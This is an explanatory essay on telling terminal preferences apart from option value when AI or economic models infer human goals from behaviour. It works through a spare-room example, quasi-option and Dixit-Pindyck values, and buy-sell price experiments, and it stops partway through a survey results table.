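# Separating terminal preferences from option value when inferring human goals

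## What is the difference between valuing a thing and keeping it available?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want by watching what they do. Economists have long estimated preferences from the choices people make over time, and since about 2000 computer scientists have written programs with a similar aim, so that a machine can serve a person's goals without being told what they are. Both fields have to account for the fact that people often choose a thing for what it may lead to later, which is sometimes just another choice. For example, a landowner may leave a plot unbuilt because the best use for it isn't clear yet, and an observer may wrongly infer that the landowner values empty land for its own sake.

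A small example shows the difficulty. Ana has a spare room and leaves it empty. If she rents it out now, she earns 4 units this year and 4 next year, and she can't ask the tenant to leave before then. If she leaves it empty, she earns nothing from it this year, but at the start of next year she finds out whether her mother needs a place to live. There is a one-half chance that her mother will need the room, and having it free for her would be worth 14 to Ana. If her mother doesn't need it, Ana can still rent it out for the second year and earn 4. Renting it out now brings 8 in total, while waiting brings 9 on average, so she waits.

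Now suppose that Ana isn't thinking of her mother and just likes having an empty room in the house, which gives her a fixed pleasure t in each period. Letting the room would still bring 4 a period, so she keeps it empty if t is above 4. A neighbour who looks in this year sees an empty room whichever motive she has. Ana could also have both motives. If she got a pleasure of 2 from the quiet and also worried about her mother, she would still leave the room empty.

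### Ends, means and open choices

Terminal value is the worth a person gives a state for its own sake. Instrumental value is the worth of a state as a means to something else the person values. One way to find out which of them is in play is to keep asking what is good about the thing. The chain of answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains, seems bound to stop somewhere, at something whose goodness doesn't derive from the goodness of anything else. If Ana likes the room empty, it stops at once: she just likes it. If she is waiting for news, the chain runs on to her mother and stops there, or a little further along. (Not everyone agrees that it stops. Pragmatists such as John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, so that no fixed list of ends exists.)

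Option value is the part of a state's instrumental value that comes from keeping later choices open. Many means have no option value. If Ana knew for certain that her mother was moving in next year, the empty room would still be a means to something she wanted, but she would have nothing left to decide. Her room is an option because she doesn't yet know whether her mother will move in, and she will be able to act on the answer when she learns it.

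Philosophers usually call terminal value "final" value, and they distinguish it from intrinsic value. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) contrasts final goods with instrumental ones, and separately contrasts the goodness a thing has in itself with the goodness it gets from its relations to other things. A final good therefore need not be good in itself. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. If that is right, Ana might come to cherish the empty room for its own sake because it stands ready for her mother. The formal models would count such an attachment as terminal, whatever its origin.

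### Reward and value

The standard model of choice over time, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for economists and computer scientists alike, is the Markov decision process. It has few ingredients:

- A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For Ana: the room is empty and there is no news yet.
- An action, a, is something the person can do in that state, such as letting the room or leaving it empty.
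- The transition probability, p(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Ana's one half belongs here.
- The discount factor, γ, is the weight a person puts on the next period relative to this one. Ana weighs both years equally, so γ = 1.
- The reward function, r(s, a), gives the worth of doing a in s, counting only what happens there and then.
- The value function, V(s), gives the total discounted reward a person can expect from s onwards, choosing as well as possible.

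Reward and value are tied together by one equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward r from the best action now plus the expected value of the state that action leads to. Terminal value is part of r, while instrumental value, including option value, appears only in the expected value of the next state.

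*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), defines a chess player's reward function as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for every other position. Keeping one's queen therefore earns no reward in itself, but it usually has high value because players with queens tend to win.

Ana's room works the same way. Setting t at 4.5 brings out how little the totals reveal:

| | Ana is waiting for news of her mother | Ana likes the room empty (t = 4.5) |
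|---|---|---|
| Reward this year from leaving it empty | 0 | 4.5 |
| Value next year of a room still empty | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total from leaving it empty | 9 | 9 |
| Total from letting it now | 8 | 8 |

The bottom two rows match exactly, so even an observer who could measure how strongly Ana prefers the empty room could not tell the two accounts apart. The accounts differ only in how they divide the 9 between reward now and value later.

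The 9 in the left-hand column also depends on the order of events. Ana learns whether her mother needs the room before choosing how to use it, so the value function V averages over the best choice in each case: 14 if her mother needs the room and 4 if not. If Ana had to settle next year's use of the room today, her best plan for an empty room would be to hold it for her mother whether or not she needs it, and the 9 would fall to 7. The drop of 2 is lost option value, and it changes only V, since the rewards stay the same.

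Value also differs from reward in that it depends on what a person believes about the world. If Ana thought the chance of her mother needing the room was one in ten, an empty room next year would be worth only 5 to her, and she would rent it out now, even though her goals would be the same. This matters for anyone trying to help her, because if she has the odds wrong, her choice will reflect that mistake as well as her goals.

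### Two kinds of preference learner

A preference learner is any system that infers what a person wants from choices, comparisons or other behaviour. Two kinds dominate the literature.

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour over time and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this problem for Markov decision processes. Later versions assume that people don't always take the best action, but are more likely to take an action the higher its reward plus expected future value. Recovering the reward is more useful than just copying the behaviour because the reward carries over to new situations. A system that copied Ana would go on leaving the room empty after her mother had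 moved in next door. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which the developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Since this kind of learner assumes that people plan ahead, it can represent the story about Ana's mother, but it can represent the story about a pleasant empty room just as well. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

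Learning from pairwise comparisons asks for less. A person looks at two short stretches of behaviour, h and h′, and says which is better. The learner then assumes that the chance of picking h depends on the difference between the rewards each stretch contains:

P(h over h′) = σ( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ r(s′ₜ, a′ₜ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly one. The learner adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. As Van Roy notes, this is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and such choice data has been important in shaping current AI products.

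The formula adds up only the rewards inside each stretch. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people don't judge that way. In their example, someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly compares two stretches of movement, one with a total reward of −1 and the other with −2. A person who believes the first leads to a dead end will sensibly pick the second, and the sum of rewards gives no reason for that choice. They make the same point with chess, where a player who cares only about winning will still tend to pick the stretch in which the opponent's queen is captured.

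Suppose Ana really is waiting for news, and she is shown two one-year clips, one of the room standing empty and one of a tenant moving in. The rewards inside the clips are 0 and 4, so under the formula she has less than a 2 percent chance of choosing the empty room, but she chooses it most of the time. The learner can fit her answers only by raising the reward of an empty room above 4, which wrongly implies that she likes empty rooms, when she is a daughter worried about the news. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the value of the state in which each clip ends to the rewards inside it, and they call the total the bootstrapped return. Ana's totals are then 9 for the empty room and 8 for the tenant, and the predicted chance of choosing the empty room rises to about 73 percent with its reward left at 0.

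### Why a helper needs to know

Misreading why a person chooses something can matter even when the learner correctly predicts the choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate the taste but eat them because she wants to be healthy and believes they are better for that. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she is eating them for her health and would love some ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will serve her more vegetables she dislikes and won't look for an ice cream that suits her.

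This case is simpler than Ana's because vegetables are a means that doesn't keep any particular option open, but the same lesson applies. An assistant that only repeated a person's own choices could ignore the difference between ends and means. The difference matters when the assistant can offer options the person didn't have when choosing, and most of an assistant's value comes from offering such options.

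Suppose Ana's assistant finds a tenant who will pay 4 for this year and is happy to leave at the end of it. If Ana is waiting for news of her mother, she collects 4 now, keeps next year's 9, and ends up with 13 instead of 9. If she likes the room empty, with t at 4.5, she gives up 4.5 this year to earn 4 and ends up with 8.5, which is 0.5 less than she would have had without the tenant.

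## How much is it worth to keep a choice open?

The tenant who is happy to leave after a year makes Ana's problem easy, because letting the room to him closes nothing off. An empty room has option value for her only while three conditions hold together. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists the same three:

- **Uncertainty.** Ana doesn't know whether her mother will need the room.
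- **Irreversibility.** An ordinary tenant stays for both years.
- **Later information.** The news about her mother arrives before Ana has to settle next year's use of the room. If it came afterwards, waiting would only cost her a year's rent.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back with a different ecology, and a firm can resell its trucks, but for less than it paid. According to the OECD chapter, some economists think that the value of keeping a choice open comes mostly from uncertainty and learning, and that irreversibility adds little.

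### From wild land to factories

Generations of analysts evaluated dams and roads by replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and approving the project if the total exceeded the cost. Anthony Fisher, who helped show what was wrong with this method, later said he had been one of them.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of developing a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

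Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe it as a shadow tax on development, the charge that would lead an analyst who ignores future news to the right choice. An analyst who forgets that Ana will hear about her mother values the empty room at 7 and letting it at 8. For Ana, the charge is 2, and it lowers the value of letting the room to 6, below the 7 for keeping it empty. The charge is never negative, because someone who receives news can always ignore it.

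Economists studying business investment independently reached the same conclusion. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should invest only when the cost of delaying a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagined a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology, but the government could reverse a decision to wait at any time, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. They compared the government's position to holding a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

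Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now earns a net $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect to net $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

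Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this work to a wide audience. Hanemann had already worked out how the environmental measure relates to the value of information in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Each literature now had its own measure, and it wasn't obvious whether the two measured the same thing.

### Three ways to value an empty room

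*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) puts both measures into one two-period model. In each period, a person either takes an irreversible step (x = 1) or holds off (x = 0). The person's payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is an unknown fact that the person learns between the periods. E is the average over the possible values of θ.

Acting now has a single value, since it leaves nothing to decide later:

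A = u₁(1) + E[ u₂(1, 1, θ) ]

Holding off has three, depending on what the person can do next.

With learning, she sees θ and then chooses:

L = u₁(0) + E[ maxₓ₂ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

With postponement only, she may still act in the second period but must choose without the news:

P = u₁(0) + maxₓ₂ E[ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

If the choice is now or never, holding off today means holding off for good:

N = u₁(0) + E[ u₂(0, 0, θ) ]

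L and P differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. In L, the person picks the best action for each θ and we then average over θ, while in P she picks the one action that does best on average.

In Ana's earlier example, the total is A = 8 if she lets the room. If she keeps it, the total is L = 9 with learning and P = 7 without. If she can never let the room after this year, N is also 7.

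The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is the net present value, A − N. It compares acting now with never acting, and for Ana it favours letting by 1. (Officials do use this kind of comparison. Livermore, in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argues that the US Department of the Interior left out the value of waiting when it planned offshore oil leases.) Three further quantities put the test right:

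- Quasi-option value is L − P, the gain from learning, given that she holds off. Ana's is 9 − 7 = 2.
- Simple option value, which is Traeger's own term, is P − N. It is the gain from being able to act later without any news. Ana's is 7 − 7 = 0, because if she had to plan blind she would hold the room for her mother anyway.
- The Dixit-Pindyck value is max(A, L) − max(A, N). It compares the best she can do when she may wait and learn with the best she can do when she must decide now or never. Ana's is 9 − 8 = 1.

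The decision rule for the first two comes from splitting up the advantage of waiting:

L − A = (L − P) + (P − N) − (A − N)

The right-hand side is quasi-option value plus simple option value minus net present value. A person should therefore act now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the other two. Ana's net present value of 1 is less than 2 + 0, so she waits.

If the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero, she should wait. If it is zero, she can rely on the ordinary test, which tells her to act now when the net present value is positive and drop the plan when it is negative.

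Changing the chance that her mother needs the room shows how these quantities come apart:

| Chance that her mother needs the room | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: let it now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| L: keep it, with learning | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| P: keep it, postponement only | 4 | 7 | 12.6 |
| N: keep it, now or never | 1.4 | 7 | 12.6 |
| Net present value of letting (A − N) | 6.6 | 1 | −4.6 |
| Quasi-option value (L − P) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
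| Simple option value (P − N) | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Best choice | let | wait | wait |

With a chance of 0.9, Ana would keep the room even if she had never heard of option value, and the news adds only a little. With a chance of 0.1, the news would still be worth 1 to her if she waited for it, but she would lose more than that by waiting, so she should let the room now. The environmental economist Myrick Freeman concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which can be positive or negative.

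All these figures depend on Ana getting the news whatever she does with the room. Sometimes people learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are rarer in conservation, where the main doubt is usually about the value of the wild land, which biologists can study without developing it. The results are also clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when a planner can develop part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

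### How large a liking would a learner have to invent?

Suppose a preference learner observes Ana leaving the room empty. Its model includes the rent, her mother and the odds, but assumes she must decide for both years today. Under that assumption, leaving the room empty is worth 7 and letting it is worth 8, so her choice looks like a mistake. To explain the choice as sensible, the learner has to assign her a liking for the empty room worth at least 1 in total.

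If the learner can also measure how strongly Ana prefers to wait, it will estimate her apparent liking for the empty room more precisely. She acts as though the empty room were worth 9, and the model accounts for 7, so the learner adds the remaining 2 to the reward function as pleasure, although it is her quasi-option value. Any learner that gets everything right except the arrival of news will make the same mistake, because the quantity it leaves out is L − P.

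A learner with no information about the mother does much worse. It has to wrongly infer a liking of at least 4 a year, or 8 over the two periods. To fit the full strength of her preference, it has to infer 4.5 a year.

The size of the error therefore depends on which part of Ana's situation the learner has missed. Her true liking for the empty room is zero in this example, and an outsider can learn little about her from the learner's estimate.

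### Do the two literatures measure the same thing?

Ana's quasi-option value is 2 and her Dixit-Pindyck value is 1, so the two measures can't be identical. Economists took some years to agree on this. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, offered a proof that the two measures are equivalent. Fisher wanted to show this because equivalence would let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

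In the notation above, Fisher wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value as max(A, L) − max(A, P). He then dropped A from both brackets, which leaves L − P, the quasi-option value. This works only if waiting is better than acting now both with and without learning. For Ana, acting now is worth 8, while waiting is worth 9 with learning and 7 without. The correct value is therefore 9 − 8 = 1, but Fisher's step gives 9 − 7 = 2.

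*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) identified the flaw. It split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", P − A, which is the value of waiting when no new information arrives. Ana's pure postponement value is 7 − 8 = −1, and adding it to her quasi-option value of 2 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 1 in the table.

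But their formula doesn't cover every case. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) went through the possibilities in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* and found that each side had overlooked one. The two values are equal if a person would hold off even without news, and being able to act later adds nothing unless she learns something. This happens in the column for a chance of 0.9, where both values are 0.4. The values differ if she would act at once without news and waits only because news is coming, as with Ana at even odds and anyone else whose choice depends on what they expect to learn.

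Traeger's general formula covers all of these:

Dixit-Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max(A − N, 0) − min(L − A, 0)

The third term subtracts what the person could have gained by acting now. The last term matters only when acting now is best, and it keeps the total from falling below zero, since nobody has to use an option. Traeger interprets quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who will wait, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of waiting for someone who will learn.

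Pindyck's widget factory example uses more of the formula than Ana's room does. A firm that commits today to building next year, whatever the price, can expect about $273, which is the simple option value. Quasi-option value is about $114. Adding the two and subtracting the $300 from building now gives about $86, as Pindyck found. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the same factory at twice the scale and gets 227 for quasi-option value and 173 for the Dixit-Pindyck value. It also reports that Fisher conceded the point in 2005. The OECD chapter still concludes that the two concepts are the same, even though it mentions Traeger's result near the start.

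Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value to someone who only needs to decide, and the other pair to someone who wants to see the trade-off. In preference inference, quasi-option value is the liking that a learner wrongly attributes to Ana when it ignores the information she expects to receive. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what Ana would lose if somebody forced her to decide now or never.

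### When the news never stops

Ana's uncertainty ends on a known date, but a landowner deciding when to build faces prices that keep changing, so the uncertainty never fully ends. McDonald and Siegel solved this version of the problem, which became the standard model in Dixit and Pindyck's book.

Let V be what the finished building would be worth today, and let I be the cost of building it, which the owner can't recover. V moves at random with volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from the finished building as a share of its value, and the owner gives up that income by waiting. F(V) is the value of the right to build.

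While the owner waits, that right pays no income. Its expected growth therefore has to match the interest the owner could earn elsewhere:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ = rF

The solution has the form F = aV^β, where β is the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β = r

The owner builds when V first reaches some threshold V\*. At that point the right to build must be worth exactly what building brings, so F(V\*) = V\* − I. The two curves must also meet without a kink, so F′(V\*) = 1, because otherwise a slightly different threshold would do better. Together these give

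V\* = β / (β − 1) × I

If volatility is 20 percent and the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, the equation for β becomes 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2 and V\* = 2I. The owner should wait until the building would be worth twice what it costs to build.

Pindyck calls a volatility of 20 percent conservative for many projects. At 30 percent the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost, and at 10 percent it falls to about 1.4. With volatility at 20 percent, doubling the payout rate to 8 percent also lowers the threshold to about 1.4, because waiting then means giving up more income.

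The right to build is worth something even when building now would gain nothing. With the original numbers, the right to build a project that just breaks even is worth 25 percent of the project's cost. McDonald and Siegel get the same figure with an interest rate of 2 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent. If the benefits tend to shrink by 5 percent a year, the right is still worth 6.3 percent of the cost.

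An observer who expects people to build as soon as a building is worth more than it costs will badly misread such an owner. If the building would be worth 1.5 times its cost and the plot stays empty, the observer must conclude that the owner values open land for its own sake at no less than half the building's cost. In the model, the owner places no such value on open land and prefers waiting to building by only a sixteenth of that cost. Whether real owners and firms wait as long as is optimal in the model is an empirical question.

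### Weisbrod's option value and existence value

These results hold even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, but an older idea, also called option value, depends on risk aversion. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod argued that people who may never visit a national park would still pay something to keep the chance of a visit. Later writers defined his option value as option price minus expected consumer surplus, which makes it a kind of risk premium. Option price is the most a person would pay in advance, whether or not they end up visiting, to have the park available. Expected consumer surplus is the average of what having it available would be worth to them once they know whether they want to go.

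This premium can be positive or negative, although economists at first expected it to be positive. Suppose Ben has 100 units of money, and his satisfaction is the square root of what he has. There is a one-half chance that his father falls ill, and without a free room Ben would then have to spend 36 on care. The room therefore saves him 18 on average. Without it, his average satisfaction is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, the same as having 81 for certain, so he would pay up to 19 for the room. Weisbrod's option value is the difference between 19 and 18, or +1, which is positive because the room works as insurance.

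Now suppose Ben's father is well, and Ben would use the room to host a friend, who has a one-half chance of being able to come. The visit would be worth 40 to Ben, or 20 on average. If he pays 19, he ends up with the equivalent of 121 if the friend comes and 81 if not. His average satisfaction is ½ × 11 + ½ × 9 = 10, the same as if he had kept his 100. So 19 is again the most he would pay, but the premium is −1, because paying in advance turns a safe position into a gamble.

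Ben doesn't learn anything in either case that he could use in a later decision. Fisher therefore calls the older concept essentially static, in contrast to quasi-option value, which is dynamic, doesn't depend on risk aversion and can't be negative. Estimating Weisbrod's premium also requires knowing the person's utility function. According to the OECD chapter, leaving the premium out causes no major error in practice.

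Existence value is the value people place on a thing existing, whether or not anyone will ever use it. Someone who will never visit the Everglades may still be glad they exist and be willing to pay to preserve them. In the terms used for Ana, this is terminal value. A person who leaves land wild for this reason isn't waiting for more information, and learning what else the land could earn wouldn't change how glad they are to have it wild.

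A cost-benefit study can add existence value to the benefits from using a place. But Fisher and Hanemann point out that if the analyst has already allowed for future information, adding quasi-option value would count the same gain twice. The OECD chapter also treats quasi-option value as the gain from deciding well, and doesn't list it among the things people value in a resource. Similarly, a preference learner's reward function needs a term for a landowner's love of wild land but not for the value of waiting.

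## Do people's prices and investments reflect the value of waiting?

Economists often infer what people want from the prices they will pay. If a collector will pay at most 600 for a painting, the textbook conclusion is that owning it is worth 600 to her. Zhao and Kling (1998), in *Real Options and the WTP/WTA Disparity*, showed that this conclusion fails when she expects to learn more about the painting and could buy it later. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Ng and Russell posed two years later.

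### Why buyers bid low and sellers ask high

In Zhao and Kling's example, an art lover is thinking of buying a painting, and a friend who deals in art can inspect it in two weeks. Call the art lover Clara, and suppose the painting is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 200 to her, so it is worth 600 on average. After the inspection, her friend will be able to tell her which. The price p will be the same in two weeks, and she can't return the painting once she has bought it. She values a gain in two weeks at nine-tenths of the same gain today.

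If she buys now, she can expect to gain

600 − p

If she waits, she will buy only if her friend's opinion is good, so she can expect

0.9 × ½ × (1,000 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 273. So Clara will pay at most about 273 today, less than half of what the painting is worth to her on average.

Now suppose she already owns the painting and gets an offer of p for it. Selling now gains her p − 600. If she waits, she will sell only if her friend's opinion is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × (p − 200). The two values are equal when p is about 927, so she will refuse anything lower.

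Clara's tastes are the same in both cases, but her buying price is 327 below the painting's average worth and her selling price is 327 above it. Zhao and Kling (2004), in *Willingness to Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment*, call this difference the commitment cost, which is what a buyer or seller loses by deciding now instead of waiting for information. In general:

Buying price = intrinsic value − the buyer's commitment cost

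Selling price = intrinsic value + the seller's commitment cost

(Intrinsic value here just means what the good is worth to the person on average. Some of that may be instrumental, for instance if Clara hopes to impress her guests.)

The commitment cost differs from quasi-option value, although both come from the chance to learn. If the painting's price is 600, a gallery could get Clara to buy today with a one-off discount of 180, which is her quasi-option value at that price. A permanent discount would have to be 327, because it also makes waiting more attractive. An observer who added Clara's quasi-option value to her bid of 273 would get 453 and still undervalue the painting.

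Uncertainty, irreversibility and later information create a commitment cost in this model only if Clara is patient enough to wait and somebody makes her name a price before she is ready. If she were perfectly patient, her buying price would fall to 200 and her selling price would rise to 1,000. But if she could choose when to trade, she would wait until there was nothing left worth learning, and her price would then be a good guide to her tastes.

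Someone who treats Clara's prices as a direct measure of her tastes will think she cares little for a painting she doesn't own and a great deal for the same painting once she owns it. In both cases, the observer overestimates how much she likes her current situation.

### Mugs, bitter liquid and lunch

Researchers had been finding such gaps for years. In the best-known experiments, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) had people trade university coffee mugs. The median seller wanted $7.12 and the median buyer offered $2.87. A third group, the "choosers", could take either a mug or cash, and they valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The popular explanation is that people value a thing more once they own it, which is called the endowment effect. On this view, the gap is a real difference in what people want, and a preference learner would be right to record it.

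Zhao and Kling reinterpret these experiments. The experimenters had found no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for tokens with a fixed cash value, where there was nothing to learn. But few people know how much they would enjoy having a mug from a university bookstore. Choosers who take the cash can still buy a mug later, so their prices are too low for the same reason as buyers' prices. The similarity between choosers' and buyers' prices therefore doesn't prove that sellers had grown attached to their mugs.

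They also drew on two odder experiments. In one, people entering an office cafeteria traded a lunch. They were hungry and had little reason to wait, and their buying and selling prices didn't differ significantly. In the other, people paid to avoid holding a very bitter liquid in their mouths for 20 seconds, or took money for doing it. The auction could run for up to ten rounds, and participants saw the going price after each one. The gap nearly vanished in groups that stopped of their own accord, and remained in the two that ran to the tenth round. (Other researchers objected that the posted prices had simply pulled people's answers together.)

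None of these experiments was designed to test the theory, and a rival theory predicts some of the same results. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Neilson, McKee and Berrens (2007), in *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, worked out what it implies for a good whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If losses count λ times as much as gains,

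selling price − buying price = (√λ − 1) / (√λ + 1) × width of the range

With λ at 2.25, the gap is a fifth of the range. It grows with uncertainty even though the person has no option to wait.

In their laboratory, participants bought and sold coupons whose cash value was drawn from a bingo cage after the trade. Some could pay a fee to undo the trade once they had seen the value. The gap between selling and buying prices generally grew with uncertainty, and the right to undo a trade narrowed it when the uncertainty was about the coupon's value. Both theories predict these results, although no single value of λ fitted every version of the experiment. To tell the theories apart, researchers had to look at how easily people could trade later.

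### At the sportscard show

*A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Kling, List and Zhao, 2010) reports experiments at a sportscard show, where people are used to trading and have a market to return to. In the first experiment, 49 people bid for a 1983 Cal Ripken Jr. baseball card with a book value of about $12. Another 41 people received the card and named the lowest price they would accept for it. The bidders received $12 beforehand so that they would be about as well off as the sellers, and the auction rules made it best for everyone to state their true price. Afterwards, participants rated how hard it would be to buy or sell the card later, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (almost impossible).

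The average bid was $7.46 and the average ask was $12.37. A smaller gap remained among people who planned to sell or trade the card anyway ($7.67 against $10.00). The endowment effect doesn't easily explain this remaining gap, since its proponents had suggested the effect shouldn't appear when people buy goods to resell.

The ratings went with the prices in the way the theory predicts. Buyers bid less if they thought the card would be hard to sell again, and more if they thought it would be hard to find later. Sellers asked for more if they thought it would be hard to buy back, and for less if they thought it would be hard to sell later. The most striking result came from sorting people by their answers:

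| What the trader expected | Average bid | Average ask |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the trade is harder than delaying it | $5.84 | $13.33 |
| Undoing the trade is easier than delaying it | $13.93 | $6.25 |

In the bottom row, traders bid more than they asked, the reverse of the usual gap. Loss aversion alone gives no reason to expect this. However, the traders' own answers determined their groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways too, as Kling and colleagues warn. Traders who thought undoing and delaying were equally hard should also have bid and asked the same amount, but they still asked for more than they bid.

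The theory also has trouble with the overall gap. In an open market, a person who buys can sell later, and a person who doesn't buy can buy later. The owner of a card has the same two options the other way round. If v is the card's uncertain worth to the trader and E(v) is its average, the prices are:

Bid = E(v) − value of being able to buy later + value of being able to sell later

Ask = E(v) + value of being able to sell later − value of being able to buy later

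These are the same sum, so buyers and sellers who agree about how hard it is to trade later should name the same price. Commitment costs alone therefore can't explain the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

Even when bids and asks agree, the price can be wrong. Suppose a card is worth 4 or 20 to a trader, with equal chances, and the market price is 12. The trouble of buying later is equivalent to a loss of 2, and the trouble of selling later to a loss of 6. The chance to buy later is then worth ½ × (20 − 12 − 2) = 3, and the chance to sell later is worth ½ × (12 − 6 − 4) = 1. A trader who owns the card has thechance to sell later but not the chance to buy later, so the trader would both bid and ask 12 − 3 + 1 = 10, although the card is worth 12 on average.

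To produce a gap between asks and bids, Kling and colleagues had to add what they call a behavioural anomaly, in which buyers expect a resale to be harder than sellers do. Buyers rated the difficulty of selling the card later at 2.41 on average, and sellers rated it at 1.96, although both were describing the same market. In the example, if sellers thought that selling later would cost only 2, the chance to sell later would be worth 3 to them, and their ask would rise to 12 while buyers still bid 10. The researchers suggest that people may like to think their own position is normal, or that sellers have had some practice at selling. The experiment doesn't show which is right. The disagreement disappeared among people who traded at more than six shows a year, but years of attending shows didn't have this effect.

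*The WTP/WTA Disparity* (Kling, List and Zhao, 2003), an earlier version, concluded that commitment costs could adequately explain the gap. The 2010 version makes a more modest claim and attributes part of the gap to the anomaly.

Their other experiment varied the options people had. The researchers gave 112 people an unopened pack of new cards, which sold for about $3 in shops, and asked for their lowest selling price. The 55 people who got no special offer asked for $4.66 on average, while another 32, who could buy the pack back a week later at the price they sold it for, asked for $3.23. This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers, not the participants, decided who got the offer.

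The remaining 25 could come back the next week and sell their pack from the researchers' table. Since this made it easier to delay a sale, it should have raised their asking price, but they asked for $3.98, less than people without this offer did. The effect wasn't statistically significant. Kling and colleagues think that a place at the table may not have been worth much, or that sellers weren't thinking about delay at all.

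Other auctions have given mixed results. Corrigan (2004) found that bids depended on how hard people thought it would be to delay or undo the purchase, as the theory predicts. But when Jayson Lusk (2003) auctioned lottery tickets, bids didn't change significantly with the amount of uncertainty or with the right to reverse the purchase.

### A lake and some apple sauce

Public goods, such as a clean lake, are a harder case because people can't buy them elsewhere later. Economists often value them with contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for a hypothetical change. *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan, 2001) used such a survey to test the theory at Clear Lake in Iowa. The survey described a plan to improve the water and asked people whether they would vote for it at a stated cost. It went to 900 nearby households, and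 about 70 percent of those it reached replied.

Some residents read that this would be their only chance to vote. Others read that if the plan failed, scientists would study the lake further and residents would vote again in one year or in five. The survey also varied the uncertainty about water clarity. Some people read that the water would be clear to a depth of 6 to 8 feet, and others read 2 to 12 feet.

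Estimated average willingness to pay, from 314 usable replies:

| | Only one vote | Second vote possible |
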